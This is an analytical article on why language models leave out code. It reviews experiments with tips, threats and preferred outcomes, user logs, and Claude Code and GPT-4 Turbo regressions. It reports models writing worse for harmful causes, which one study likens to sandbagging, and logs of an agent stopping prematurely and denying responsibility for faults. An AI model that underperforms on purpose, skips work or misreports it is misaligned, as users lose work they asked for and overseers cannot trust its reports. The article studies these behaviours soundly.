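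The experimenter should decide in advance that the main comparison is between December and the other eleven months. If the date had no effect, testing all 66 pairs of months at the 5% level would still produce about three false positives on average, and December would rank last one time in twelve.

To allow for the arbitrary effects of individual dates, the experimenter can repeatedly pick five of the 60 dates at random, label them "December", and recalculate the difference. If these random groups often differ from the rest by as much as the real December dates do, the result is ordinary variation between dates. A real winter-break effect should produce a larger difference than most of the random groups do, and should appear in several models trained on human text.

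## Offering rewards, threats and pleas

A tip, a threat or a plea gives a model a direct reason to do more work, whereas a date gives it at most an indirect reason to do less. These prompts should lead to more complete code if either motivational explanation is right, but not if a mechanical one is. Users began trying them within weeks of GPT-4 Turbo's release. Researchers have since tested them in much larger experiments, though mostly on tasks other than coding.

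### Early tests

On 1 December 2023, a programmer who posts on X as Thebes reported that ChatGPT gave longer responses when she offered it a tip. She had joked about tipping it a few days earlier, and somebody had asked whether it would help. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses*, she asked ChatGPT for the code of a simple convolutional network, a type of neural network often used on images. One version of the prompt withheld the tip, and two others offered $20 or $200 for a "perfect solution". She compared the versions by averaging the length of five responses. ChatGPT did not mention the tip until she brought it up, and then it declined the money.

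Each average covers only five responses. If Thebes's answers varied in length as much as those in Lynch's test, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 400 characters, nearly a tenth of the average length in Lynch's test. Thebes also attributed the extra length to more detail and added information, so the shorter answers may have contained all the code. Both offers of money were for a perfect solution, so the request for better work could have had an effect even without the tip. A fairer comparison would include the request for a perfect solution in every prompt and change only the money.

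Aider's benchmark gave the opposite result later that month. Gauthier added a prompt saying that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and had a fear of truncated code. On 89 refactoring tasks, GPT-4 Turbo scored worse with this prompt than without it, whether it used SEARCH/REPLACE blocks or unified diffs. He published no figures for the drop. Because he combined all four appeals, one of them could have helped while the others did more harm. The lower scores may also reflect more formatting errors rather than more missing code. The test is therefore good evidence that these popular remedies did not fix the problem, but weak evidence about how they affected the amount of code left out. Gauthier also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, which did much less for the score than unified diffs did.

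In February 2024, a blogger tested 18 incentives one at a time by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories exactly 200 characters long, with 100 stories per prompt. The promises included $500, concert tickets and world peace, and the threats ranged from a fine to death. Some incentives brought the lengths closer to 200, but most of the p-values were high. The blogger rightly declined to treat the few below 0.05 as evidence, because 18 independent tests of incentives that do nothing have about a 60% chance of producing at least one that low.

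The blogger then combined promises and threats in 100 ways and had GPT-4 write a short news article for each combination and rate the articles. The ratings showed no pattern. The highest-rated article came from a prompt that promised to make the model's mother proud and threatened it with losing its job, two incentives that had done poorly in the first test. Another top-rated article came from a prompt with no incentive. The blogger called the result inconclusive.

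### Why a null result needs a positive control

A test can find no effect because the incentive does nothing or because the test could not have detected a change. A model writes in tokens of varying length and has no reliable way to count characters, so it might miss a 200-character target whatever the incentive. A tip also can't reduce missing code on tasks where the model already writes all the code.

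A positive control, such as a plain instruction to do better work, helps separate these possibilities. If the instruction raises the score and the tip doesn't, the test can detect an improvement, and the tip probably has little effect. If neither raises the score, the experiment shows almost nothing about tips.

The control should also resemble the incentive as closely as possible. An instruction to do better work can show that the answers have room to improve and that the judges notice improvement, but not that a promise about what will happen after the task can affect the answer.

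### Offering outcomes that the model prefers

Another weakness of a tip as a test is that a model may have no use for money. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore began by measuring what each model prefers. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, thousands of choices between two outcomes. Three of the four domains of outcomes concerned saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species, and the fourth was political policies.

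From these choices, Zhou and Ackerman estimated a utility for each outcome, a number on a common scale. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model should be to choose the outcome with the higher utility. The estimates correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and domain. As expected, saving more members of the same group nearly always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

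The researchers then gave the models four writing tasks: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. Each prompt described a competition and said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The prompts came in pairs that were identical except that one outcome was from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other was from the bottom third. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and domain, for a total of 8,400.

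Three other models judged which text in each pair was better, without seeing the promised outcomes. They judged every pair in both orders because a judge may favor whichever text comes first. The majority decided the winner. The win rates below leave out ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Text counted as winning | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success funds a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
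| Exhortation to do well, or none | Exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" at the task | World-class | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Success funds a harmful cause, or no sponsor | Harmful cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit after correction for the number of comparisons. Grant abstracts came closest, with a win rate of 53.8% and an interval from 49.5% to 58.3%, so a small effect on that task remains possible. The judges declared ties in 54% of the pairs, which suggests many texts were about equally good.

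The positive control was an exhortation at the end of one of two prompts, which said that the competition was important and that the model needed to perform well. In both cases, success funded healthcare at a children's hospital. The exhortation clearly improved the results in 25 of the 28 combinations, including all 21 for essays, abstracts and incident reports. It also made incident reports an average of 66 words longer, with more concrete action items, whereas a preferred outcome changed their length by fewer than two words.

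Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations for the missing effect:

- The models might already have been doing their best. But texts written for a high-ranked outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons with the ordinary prompt that the exhortation had easily beaten.
- The outcomes might have been too similar in utility. But each additional unit of difference multiplied the odds of winning by only 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14.
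- The models might have needed time to take in what was at stake. But allowing them to reason before writing their essays did not produce an effect either.

In the second check, the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%. This is a slight hint of an effect, but the win rate did not rise steadily across the other groups, and one group out of ten will often stand out by chance. The result is therefore a reason to test more extreme outcomes, not evidence of an incentive.

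The exhortation is an imperfect control for the incentive. It came at the end of the prompt and directly addressed the quality of the work, while the promised outcome came earlier and was followed by an instruction to focus only on the task. The exhortation also said the competition was important, so it was partly a plea. Its effect could come from a model following an instruction or from a model imitating a person who has learned that the work matters.

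### Success that serves a harmful cause

The last row of the table is the best evidence for a motivational explanation. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes for it that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting. Some models refused to write anything, and the researchers removed those refusals before judging. The remaining texts still lost to texts from prompts without a sponsor. They did worst on grant abstracts, where they won 29.9% of comparisons. The effect was uncertain for essays and incident reports, where the intervals included 50%.

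The losing texts were also shorter, by an average of 15 words for essays, 20 for abstracts and 25 for incident reports. The losing abstracts were weaker on evaluation plans, risk mitigation and measurable impact. A writer can leave these out of a proposal without making it look unfinished, so this pattern is closer to elision than a general drop in quality would be.

This result also helps interpret the null result. It shows that a promise about what will follow from success can affect the work, even though the sponsor is imaginary in both experiments. A model might disbelieve the offer to save a thousand lives, but it would then have equal reason to disbelieve the offer to fund something harmful.

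One explanation is reluctance, meaning that the model, or the character it imitates, prefers the cause to fail and therefore does a worse job. If so, quality should tend to be lower for outcomes that the model ranks low. Five of the seven models ranked a total national ban on abortion as the worst policy, yet larger utility gaps did not lead to significantly higher win rates in any domain. However, most of the low-ranked outcomes in the other three domains were mildly good, such as saving one person instead of a thousand, so reluctance might begin only with outcomes that a model considers harmful.

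The alternative is a trained pattern like refusal. Safety training teaches models to decline some requests, and when a prompt resembles those requests, a model may produce something between a refusal and a full answer. It would not need to consider what its success would bring about. The researchers' selection of causes favors this explanation, as do the outright refusals that some of the same prompts produced. The filters may also have missed a few partial refusals, which would lower the win rate even if the model did not deliberately hold back in the other texts.

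Zhou and Ackerman compare the effect to sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. A further experiment could test this comparison with two prompts, one saying that the sponsor will fund the harmful cause only if the entry wins, and the other that the sponsor will fund it regardless. Writing badly can prevent the harm only in the first case, so a model trying to prevent it should write worse in that case than in the second. A pattern triggered by the mention of harm should lower quality about equally in both. An imitated character might still write badly in the second case out of distaste for the sponsor, so equal drops would not rule out every form of imitation.

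### Reported motivation and the quality of the work

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked models more directly how motivated they were. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,305 small tasks in areas such as programming, creative writing and puzzles. Before each task, the model rated its motivation from 1 to 100. It did the task in a separate session, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and GPT-4o graded the answer from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including completeness and apparent effort.

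The ratings were fairly consistent: when the researchers asked twice, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.88. Coding tasks tended to get high ratings, and repetitive ones such as counting to a billion got low ones. Ratings given before the task had a correlation of 0.33 with overall performance and 0.18 with the number of tokens in the answer. For ratings given afterwards, the correlations were 0.41 and 0.30, but by then the model had its answer in its context and could have been rating its quality.

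A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance, and differences between tasks could produce it without any motivation. The set included 169 tasks with physical actions, which a language model can't perform, and 70 that it should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. A model may report low motivation for these because it can't or shouldn't do them, and its answers will get low grades for the same reason. Explanations of very low ratings often contained words such as "capable", "physical" and "illegal". Reported motivation also correlated at 0.78 with the model's confidence in its ability to do a task.

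Changing the motivation while keeping the task the same avoids this problem. Nahum and colleagues did this with ten sentences placed before the task, including a promise of $1,000 for completing it successfully. These are the averages across the five models for six of the ten sentences and for prompts without one.

| Added sentence | Reported motivation before the task | Judged performance | Tokens in the answer |
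|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
| Effort is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

The reward raised reported motivation and lowered judged performance in all five models. The threat of punishment also raised motivation and lowered performance on average, and it lowered performance more than calling the task meaningless did. Much of that drop came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 5.28 to 3.75, but the other four models' scores also fell. Prompts that changed a model's reported motivation did not reliably change its performance in the same direction.

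Nahum and colleagues conclude that motivation organizes the behavior of these models, partly because the two discouraging sentences reduced both reported motivation and performance. But average performance was lower with each of the ten sentences than without one, although the difference for the sentence about competition could be due to chance. The experiment had no placebo sentence, so adding any text at all may account for some of the lower performance. Telling a model that there is no point in trying hard also works as an instruction to write less, much as a word limit does.

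Offering money had no consistent effect on the token counts, even between two models from the same company, which bears on Thebes's result. With the $1,000 reward, Gemini's answers were 9% longer, GPT-4o's were 10% shorter, and GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. Gemini's answers with the reward averaged about 830 tokens and scored higher for effort, but their overall performance fell. Some of them may have been cut off by the 1,000-token limit.

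The offers had a clearer effect on choices. In another experiment, the models chose between two tasks, one of which had an added sentence. They chose that task 81% of the time when the sentence offered a $1,000 reward and 12.5% of the time when it described the task as futile. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models show consistent preferences when choosing, but that these preferences do not affect the quality of their writing. A promised reward may also indicate which task the user wants done, in which case choosing it would be ordinary helpfulness.

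### Money and a human persona

If a model imitates people, an offer of money should matter most when the prompt tells it to act as a person. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Artificial Effort* with 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Each model attempted each task 20 times under every prompt, for a total of 3,680 attempts per prompt.

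Two of the prompts offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and two said there was no payment. One prompt in each pair also told the model it was a human participant in an academic experiment. A fifth prompt mentioned neither money nor a human role.

| | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Human participant | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The fifth prompt gave 68.5%. If the attempts are treated as independent, the effect of money with the standard prompt has a rough 95% interval from −1.6 to +2.6 percentage points. Belotti and colleagues also checked whether the bonus helped some models and hurt others. A model that did better on one task often did worse on another, as would be expected from random variation.

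The design suits a test of imitation because it includes the case in which imitation should be strongest. But it has no positive control: without an instruction to work harder for comparison, nobody can tell how much the scores could have risen. On four of the eight tasks, the models averaged at least 90% accuracy with the neutral prompt, which left little room for improvement. They averaged only 25% on Sudoku and 27% on counting zeros, probably because of limited ability. Answers also had to be exactly right to count, so a more careful but still imperfect attempt would not have raised the score.

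The model may not have adopted the human role either. Assigning the role changed accuracy by half a point or less, although people get tired and make arithmetic mistakes. All the prompts asked for answers that were as accurate as possible, and the model may have followed this instruction instead of the role. If so, it wasn't imitating a worker whom money could motivate. A control for this part could ask the model to act as a careless or exhausted participant and check that its accuracy falls.

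Belotti and colleagues' explanation of the result goes beyond their data. They write that language models have no effort to adjust because each request triggers a fixed process set by the model's architecture. The architecture roughly fixes the computation per token, but not the number of tokens. A model can reason for longer or write a fuller answer, and Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation led unchanged models to write longer and better texts. Counting the reasoning tokens under each prompt would test whether offering money affects this kind of effort even when accuracy stays the same.

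### What carries over to missing code

Two experiments tested incentives on coding tasks. In one, Zhou and Ackerman ran a small version of their test on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition-style programming problems. The models solved 57.7% of the problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none. As in the writing tasks, the preferred outcome gave no advantage.

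Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, ran a much larger test with five open models. They wrote prompts based on seven tactics people use to influence one another at work, drawn from research in organizational psychology, and included two versions of the threat. One prompt offered to credit the model and adopt its answer as the reference solution. Others flattered it, asked for a favor as a friend, or warned of "very negative consequences" if the work fell short. The models attempted 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench and 485 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects.

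On LiveCodeBench, both versions of the threat led to fewer correct solutions than a neutral request (p = 0.002 and p = 0.03), though the differences were small compared with those between models. The offer of credit, the flattery and the personal plea made no significant difference to correctness. On SWE-bench Verified, none of the tactics had a clear effect, but results varied much more from run to run, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

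The neutral request was one sentence long and the others were several, so this experiment also lacked a proper placebo. But the flattery and the plea were long too, and they did not significantly reduce correctness, so the wording of the threats is a more likely cause of the drop in correctness than their length. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate coercive language with shorter, less deliberate answers. This would be a mechanical explanation.

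The threats do not appear to have made the models leave out code. On LiveCodeBench, the number of lines of code did not differ significantly between tactics, and threats led to a smaller share of comments, whereas replacing code with comments would be expected to increase that share. In one example, Llama 3.1 wrote a complete function under threat but used the wrong algorithm. On SWE-bench Verified, threats led to longer code than the neutral request, but that comparison covered only successful repairs, so it excluded most cases where something important was missing.

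None of the experiments since 2023 counted lazy comments or stubs. LiveCodeBench problems usually need only a short program, and any serious gap would make the tests fail, so the pass rates limit how much elision an incentive could have caused or prevented there. They provide little information about long files, where GPT-4 Turbo left out most of its code. An agent deciding whether to continue or stop is making something like a choice between tasks, and offers of money affected such choices in Nahum and colleagues' experiment. A reward could therefore change when an agent stops even if it doesn't change how completely the agent writes each function.

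The findings that transfer most safely are about method. A direct request for better work had a large effect in the one study that included it, while rewards had little or none. When an offer of money seems to produce fuller code, the experimenter should first check whether the offer also contained a request for fuller code. A test on missing code could use long methods that the model has to move, ask for the complete method in every prompt, and add one of these sentences:

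| Added sentence | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark of similar length | The effect of any added sentence |
| A $200 tip if no line is missing | The promise of a reward |
| A $200 tip whatever the model returns | The mention of money without a reason to work |
| A penalty if any line is missing | The threat |
| A strong appeal to write out every line | Positive control for less missing code |
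| Permission to abbreviate code the user already has | Positive control for more missing code |

The comparison between the two tips is the most informative. If the model responds to incentives, it should leave out less code when the tip depends on completeness than when it doesn't. If the word "tip" merely tends to appear near longer answers in the training text, both offers should have about the same effect. The conditional tip repeats the request for complete code, so it must also work better than the direct appeal to be strong evidence that the model responds to incentives.

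The experiment also needs tasks on which the model often leaves out code. If 30% of answers normally have gaps, the experimenter needs about 290 independent answers per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. If only 5% have gaps, detecting a proportionally equal fall, to about 3.3%, takes about 2,250 answers per condition. Short programming problems would therefore be a poor choice for testing a current model, even in very large numbers.

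## Tracing a decline to a product setting or a model version

When users complain that a model has become lazy, the investigator has to work out afterward what changed, if anything, whereas an experimenter who adds a tip or a threat to a prompt already knows. Any change may have been in the model, in the harness, or only in users' work and expectations.

### Finding out what changed

The quickest check is to run the same saved tasks through the product that people are complaining about and through the API, the interface that programs use to send requests to a model. The API run uses a fixed snapshot, prompt and settings. Both runs need earlier results for comparison. If nobody saved any, running the same snapshot in an older version of the harness can produce them.

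| Fixed prompt through the API | Same tasks in the product | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than before | Worse | The harness |
| Worse | Worse | The model, or the machines and software that run it |
| No worse than before | No worse than before | Neither, or a condition that the saved tasks don't reproduce |

A comparison can show a decline only if the tasks are the same. In April 2026 some users cited falling benchmark results as proof that Claude Opus 4.6 had declined. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the results came from different sets of tests. Where the sets overlapped, he saw only small differences.

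The harness can also change which model handles a request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Reddit users complained this happened more often than they expected and was visible only in the detailed logs. An investigator should therefore record which model answered each request.

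Such a search can end without finding a cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated complaints that began around the launch of a new model in September 2025. The team tested every version of the program from 0.40 onward and every prompt change from the previous two months, and found nothing that explained a decline. It also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months and found only one difference, two extra line breaks, which did not affect performance.

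The team found smaller problems. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Performance also fell each time Codex compacted a conversation, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also connected more tools to the agent. Tibo concludes that no single large fault explained the complaints. Engineers who examine a complicated product for a week will nearly always find some faults, so finding one doesn't establish that it caused the complaints.

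### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described weeks of complaints about Claude on X, GitHub and Reddit. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, as in the first row of the table above.

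| In effect (2026) | Change | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | Word limits in the system prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Because each change reached different users at different times, the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation in feedback.

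The dates also allow a check that Anthropic did not publish. Between 10 and 16 April, none of the three changes was in effect for users who had installed the latest version. If the list of causes is complete, new problems should have become rarer in those six days. A count of complaints would have to go by the date of the faulty session, since people often post days later.

### Lower default effort

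Effort is a setting that controls how much work a model does on a request. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with effort set to high, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic then made medium the default and told users about it in the program. Most users kept the new default, even after the company made the setting easier to see. Anthropic later called the change "the wrong tradeoff" and reversed it.

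Anthropic had therefore seen the loss of quality in the tests and judged it acceptable. A loss that is small on average can still be large on the hardest tasks, which matter most to the users who complained.

Claude Code's effort level is a setting that the model is trained to respond to, although the name suggests a motivational explanation. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), the program sends the effort level to the model along with the prompt, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level. At low effort, it reads fewer files, checks less of its work and returns to the user sooner. The guide recommends raising the level when Claude skips a file, doesn't run the tests or abandons a refactoring partway through. These faults are close to what people call laziness, so a low setting could plausibly lead to missing code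 as well. A low setting would therefore be a useful positive control in an experiment on elision.

Effort also complicates comparisons between models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Effort* lists the default as medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and high for Opus 5. A developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without setting the level therefore lowers the effort as well as changing the model, and may blame the new model for doing less. Choosing the same level for both doesn't fully solve this, because levels with the same name can produce different amounts of thinking. Sonnet 5.5, for example, is calibrated differently from Sonnet 5. It is fairer to run each model at every level and plot the results against the tokens used.

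Answer length is weak evidence of which effort setting was used. According to the documentation, effort affects all output tokens, including those in tool calls, but lowering it on Opus 5 doesn't reliably shorten the replies people see.

### A bug that deleted earlier reasoning

Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation, so that on later turns the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache a processed copy of recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper. After a period without activity, the cached copy expires and the server has to process the whole conversation again.

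The March change was meant to reduce that cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once and then carry on as usual. Because of the bug, it deleted everything except the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program deleted even the reasoning from the current turn. Anthropic says Claude kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing so, which users saw as forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools.

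An agent in this state might also leave a job half done because it had lost the reasoning behind its plan. This could look like unwillingness to an observer, although Anthropic does not report how often it happened.

Human and AI code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Idle sessions are routine for some users, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post about Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones. A benchmark that starts every task in a new session would miss this kind of fault, however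 many tasks it contained.

### Word limits and line-by-line ablation

Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt when it released the model on 16 April. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

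While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt. In an ablation, the experimenter removes one part of a system and measures what changes. Here the parts were lines of the system prompt:

1. Run a set of evaluations with the full prompt.
2. Remove one line and run the same evaluations again.
3. Put the line back, remove the next one, and repeat.

The effect of a line is the score with the full prompt minus the score without that line. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations than it had used before, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

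The earlier tests had covered too narrow a range of tasks to show the drop. They may also have included too few runs to detect a loss this small. Suppose a model passes 70% of an evaluation's tasks and adding a line to the prompt lowers this to 67%. With independent runs, an experimenter needs about 3,750 runs per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With 200 runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself.

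Testing many lines on many evaluations creates the opposite risk, since some lines will appear harmful by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in both models, but Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations, the number of runs or a margin of error. The evidence was enough to justify removing one sentence, which would do little harm if the finding were wrong, but a researcher would need more to estimate the size of the effect.

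Removing one line at a time can also miss lines whose effects depend on each other. If a prompt asks for brevity twice and either request is enough to lower quality, removing only one changes nothing, so both lines would seem harmless. Testing every combination avoids this but quickly becomes impractical, because 20 lines have more than a million combinations. Anthropic says the word limits did harm when combined with other prompt changes, so the same instruction might have a different effect in another prompt. Replacing the instruction with a placebo line would help here too.

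It is less obvious why a limit on conversation should affect code, since Claude Code writes to files through tool calls and the instruction limited only the text between them and at the end. However, a model may write better code after explaining its plan or checking a detail in words, and the limit could have cut that text short. InfoQ describes a Reddit user who gave a similar explanation and said the instruction was still in the prompt after Anthropic announced its removal. The user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits before each edit and reported better results. InfoQ takes this to confirm Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed several things at once and the user had no comparison group.

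Anthropic says that all three changes harmed the quality of the work in general, but it published no counts of stubs, lazy comments or missing code. The episode is good evidence that a harness can make an unchanged model seem worse, but it does not show whether any of these settings made the model leave out more code.

### What users' own logs showed

Before Anthropic published its account, Stella Laurenzo of AMD posted an analysis of Claude Code logs on GitHub. She said the tool had become less effective since about February, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) gives full tables for an analysis with the same totals, 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that analysis from one user's logs. Its main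 finding is that Claude read less code before changing it.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to a file Claude had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Most of the fall in reads per edit came before Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March. The ratio dropped from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the next week. None of Anthropic's three changes can have caused that drop, because none had happened yet.

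Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, mentioned another change in his reply. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think. That date fits the decline better, but the new model and the new thinking mode arrived at about the same time. The tables don't separate sessions by model, so they can't show which of the two mattered.

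benvanik blames a different change, which hid Claude's reasoning from the logs in stages between 5 and 12 March. Cherny answered that this affected only the display. It also came too late to explain the February drop. The same logs put the median length of Claude's reasoning at about 2,200 characters in early February and 720 by the end of the month, while the reasoning was still visible.

The user's work had also changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two projects, but in early March the user ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Some projects need more reading than others, and writing new files needs less than changing existing ones. The percentages in the table also imply that the first period, which serves as the baseline, contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the others.

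The most quoted figure is the weakest, and it comes from a script the user wrote to block Claude from ending a turn when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". The script fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, and benvanik calls the script unnecessary in the earlier period, so it may not have been running then. Searching the earlier logs for the same phrases would give a fair comparison. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176. Only 18 cases were labeled as premature stopping, while in 73 Claude denied responsibility for a fault.

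A separate exchange suggests that Anthropic's list of three causes was incomplete. After reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, bcherny reported that every request was set to high effort. On the turns where Claude made up facts, such as a version number, adaptive thinking had produced no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Five transcripts can't show how common this was, but they rule out the lower default effort as the cause in those sessions.

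### When the model itself changed

GPT-4 Turbo is a case where the model certainly changed. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview and said it would complete tasks such as code generation "more thoroughly than the previous preview model". OpenAI's statement the month before was about a model that it said it had not changed. Now anyone could compare the old and new snapshots directly, and Aider did so with its refactoring benchmark.

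The table combines Aider's leaderboard with the December 2023 score for SEARCH/REPLACE blocks from Aider's original test.

| Snapshot | Completed with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks | Completed with unified diffs | Correct format with unified diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 20% | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | Higher than November (no figure published) | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | 21.4% | 34.1% | 30.7% |

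With unified diffs, the January snapshot completed 30 tasks and the November snapshot completed 45. If the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Formatting errors probably don't explain the gap, because the January snapshot used the correct format more often. At least 12 of its tasks failed despite correct formatting. Missing code may be the reason, but Aider published no count of lazy comments for the January snapshot.

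Aider found that with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks, the January snapshot did better than the November one, though worse than either did with unified diffs. Aider still judged the January snapshot lazier overall, which gives more weight to the results with unified diffs, where the November snapshot did better.

The April snapshot shows the same dependence on format. It completed about 15 fewer tasks than the November snapshot with unified diffs, but almost the same number with SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. On Aider's short exercises it scored 62%, against 63–66% for the other GPT-4 models, a difference that Aider's post described as probably too small to be significant. The same post called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model "by a significant margin" on the refactoring tasks. On the later leaderboard, though, the April and January snapshots each completed about 30 tasks.

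The score therefore depends on both the model and the format, so a ranking of snapshots by "laziness" holds only for the format used. Part of the November snapshot's lead may exist because Gauthier picked unified diffs for it and its successors had to use the same format. A similar problem affected an older model when Anthropic wrote word limits for Opus 4.7 that also lowered the score of Opus 4.6.

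OpenAI's description of the January release could also be correct for other uses. A model may write a new program more completely in a chat window and still do worse at moving an old method with a diff. OpenAI published no figures that would show whether this happened. A proper comparison would run both snapshots in several formats, including plain chat, and count the code missing from each first answer. If the newer snapshot left out more code in every format, the model change would be the likely cause. If which snapshot did worse depended on the format, as it did in Aider's scores, a developer could fix much of the problem by changing the harness.

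## What prompt and format tests can show about training

Prompt and format tests keep a model's parameters fixed and vary the text it receives, so they show what the trained model responds to. They don't show how it came to respond that way, because they don't vary its training data or what its developer rewarded. Comparing two snapshots has a similar limit, since it can show that a model changed but not which part of its training caused the change.

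GPT-4 Turbo wrote fewer lazy comments in unified diffs than in SEARCH/REPLACE blocks. This result would be the same under three different explanations, so it can't show which is correct. Diffs in the model's training text may seldom have contained such comments. The people who rated its answers may have favored short ones in chat and never rated a diff. Or OpenAI may have penalized long chat answers to save money and left diffs alone.

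### Three possible origins of elision

Models learn from a lot of abbreviated code in forum answers and documentation. Documentation uses stubs wherever the body of a function doesn't matter. For example, the sample edit in OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* replaces one stub with another, because its only purpose is to show the layout.

Models could also learn to leave out code through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes answers similar to the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests or a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers human raters would prefer. If raters liked brief answers, or the reward model wrongly learned that they did, abbreviated code could score well even if nobody intended it to.

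Or the developer may have wanted to save computation, for instance by subtracting a small amount from the score for every token. Such a penalty and a preference for brevity both act through the reward, and they differ mainly in what the developer intended.

| Test or change | Elided code in the training text | Raters or reward models favored brevity | Developer saved computation |
|---|---|---|---|
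| Prompt: ask for a unified diff | Less elision, if diffs in the text had little | Less, if raters judged only chat answers | Less, if the penalty covered only chat answers |
| Prompt: appeal for complete code | Less, if such appeals usually precede full code | Less, if raters also valued obedience to instructions | Less, if obedience earned more than brevity did |
| Prompt: offer a tip | Little change | Little change | Little change |
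| Training: leave out elided code | Less | Little change | Little change |
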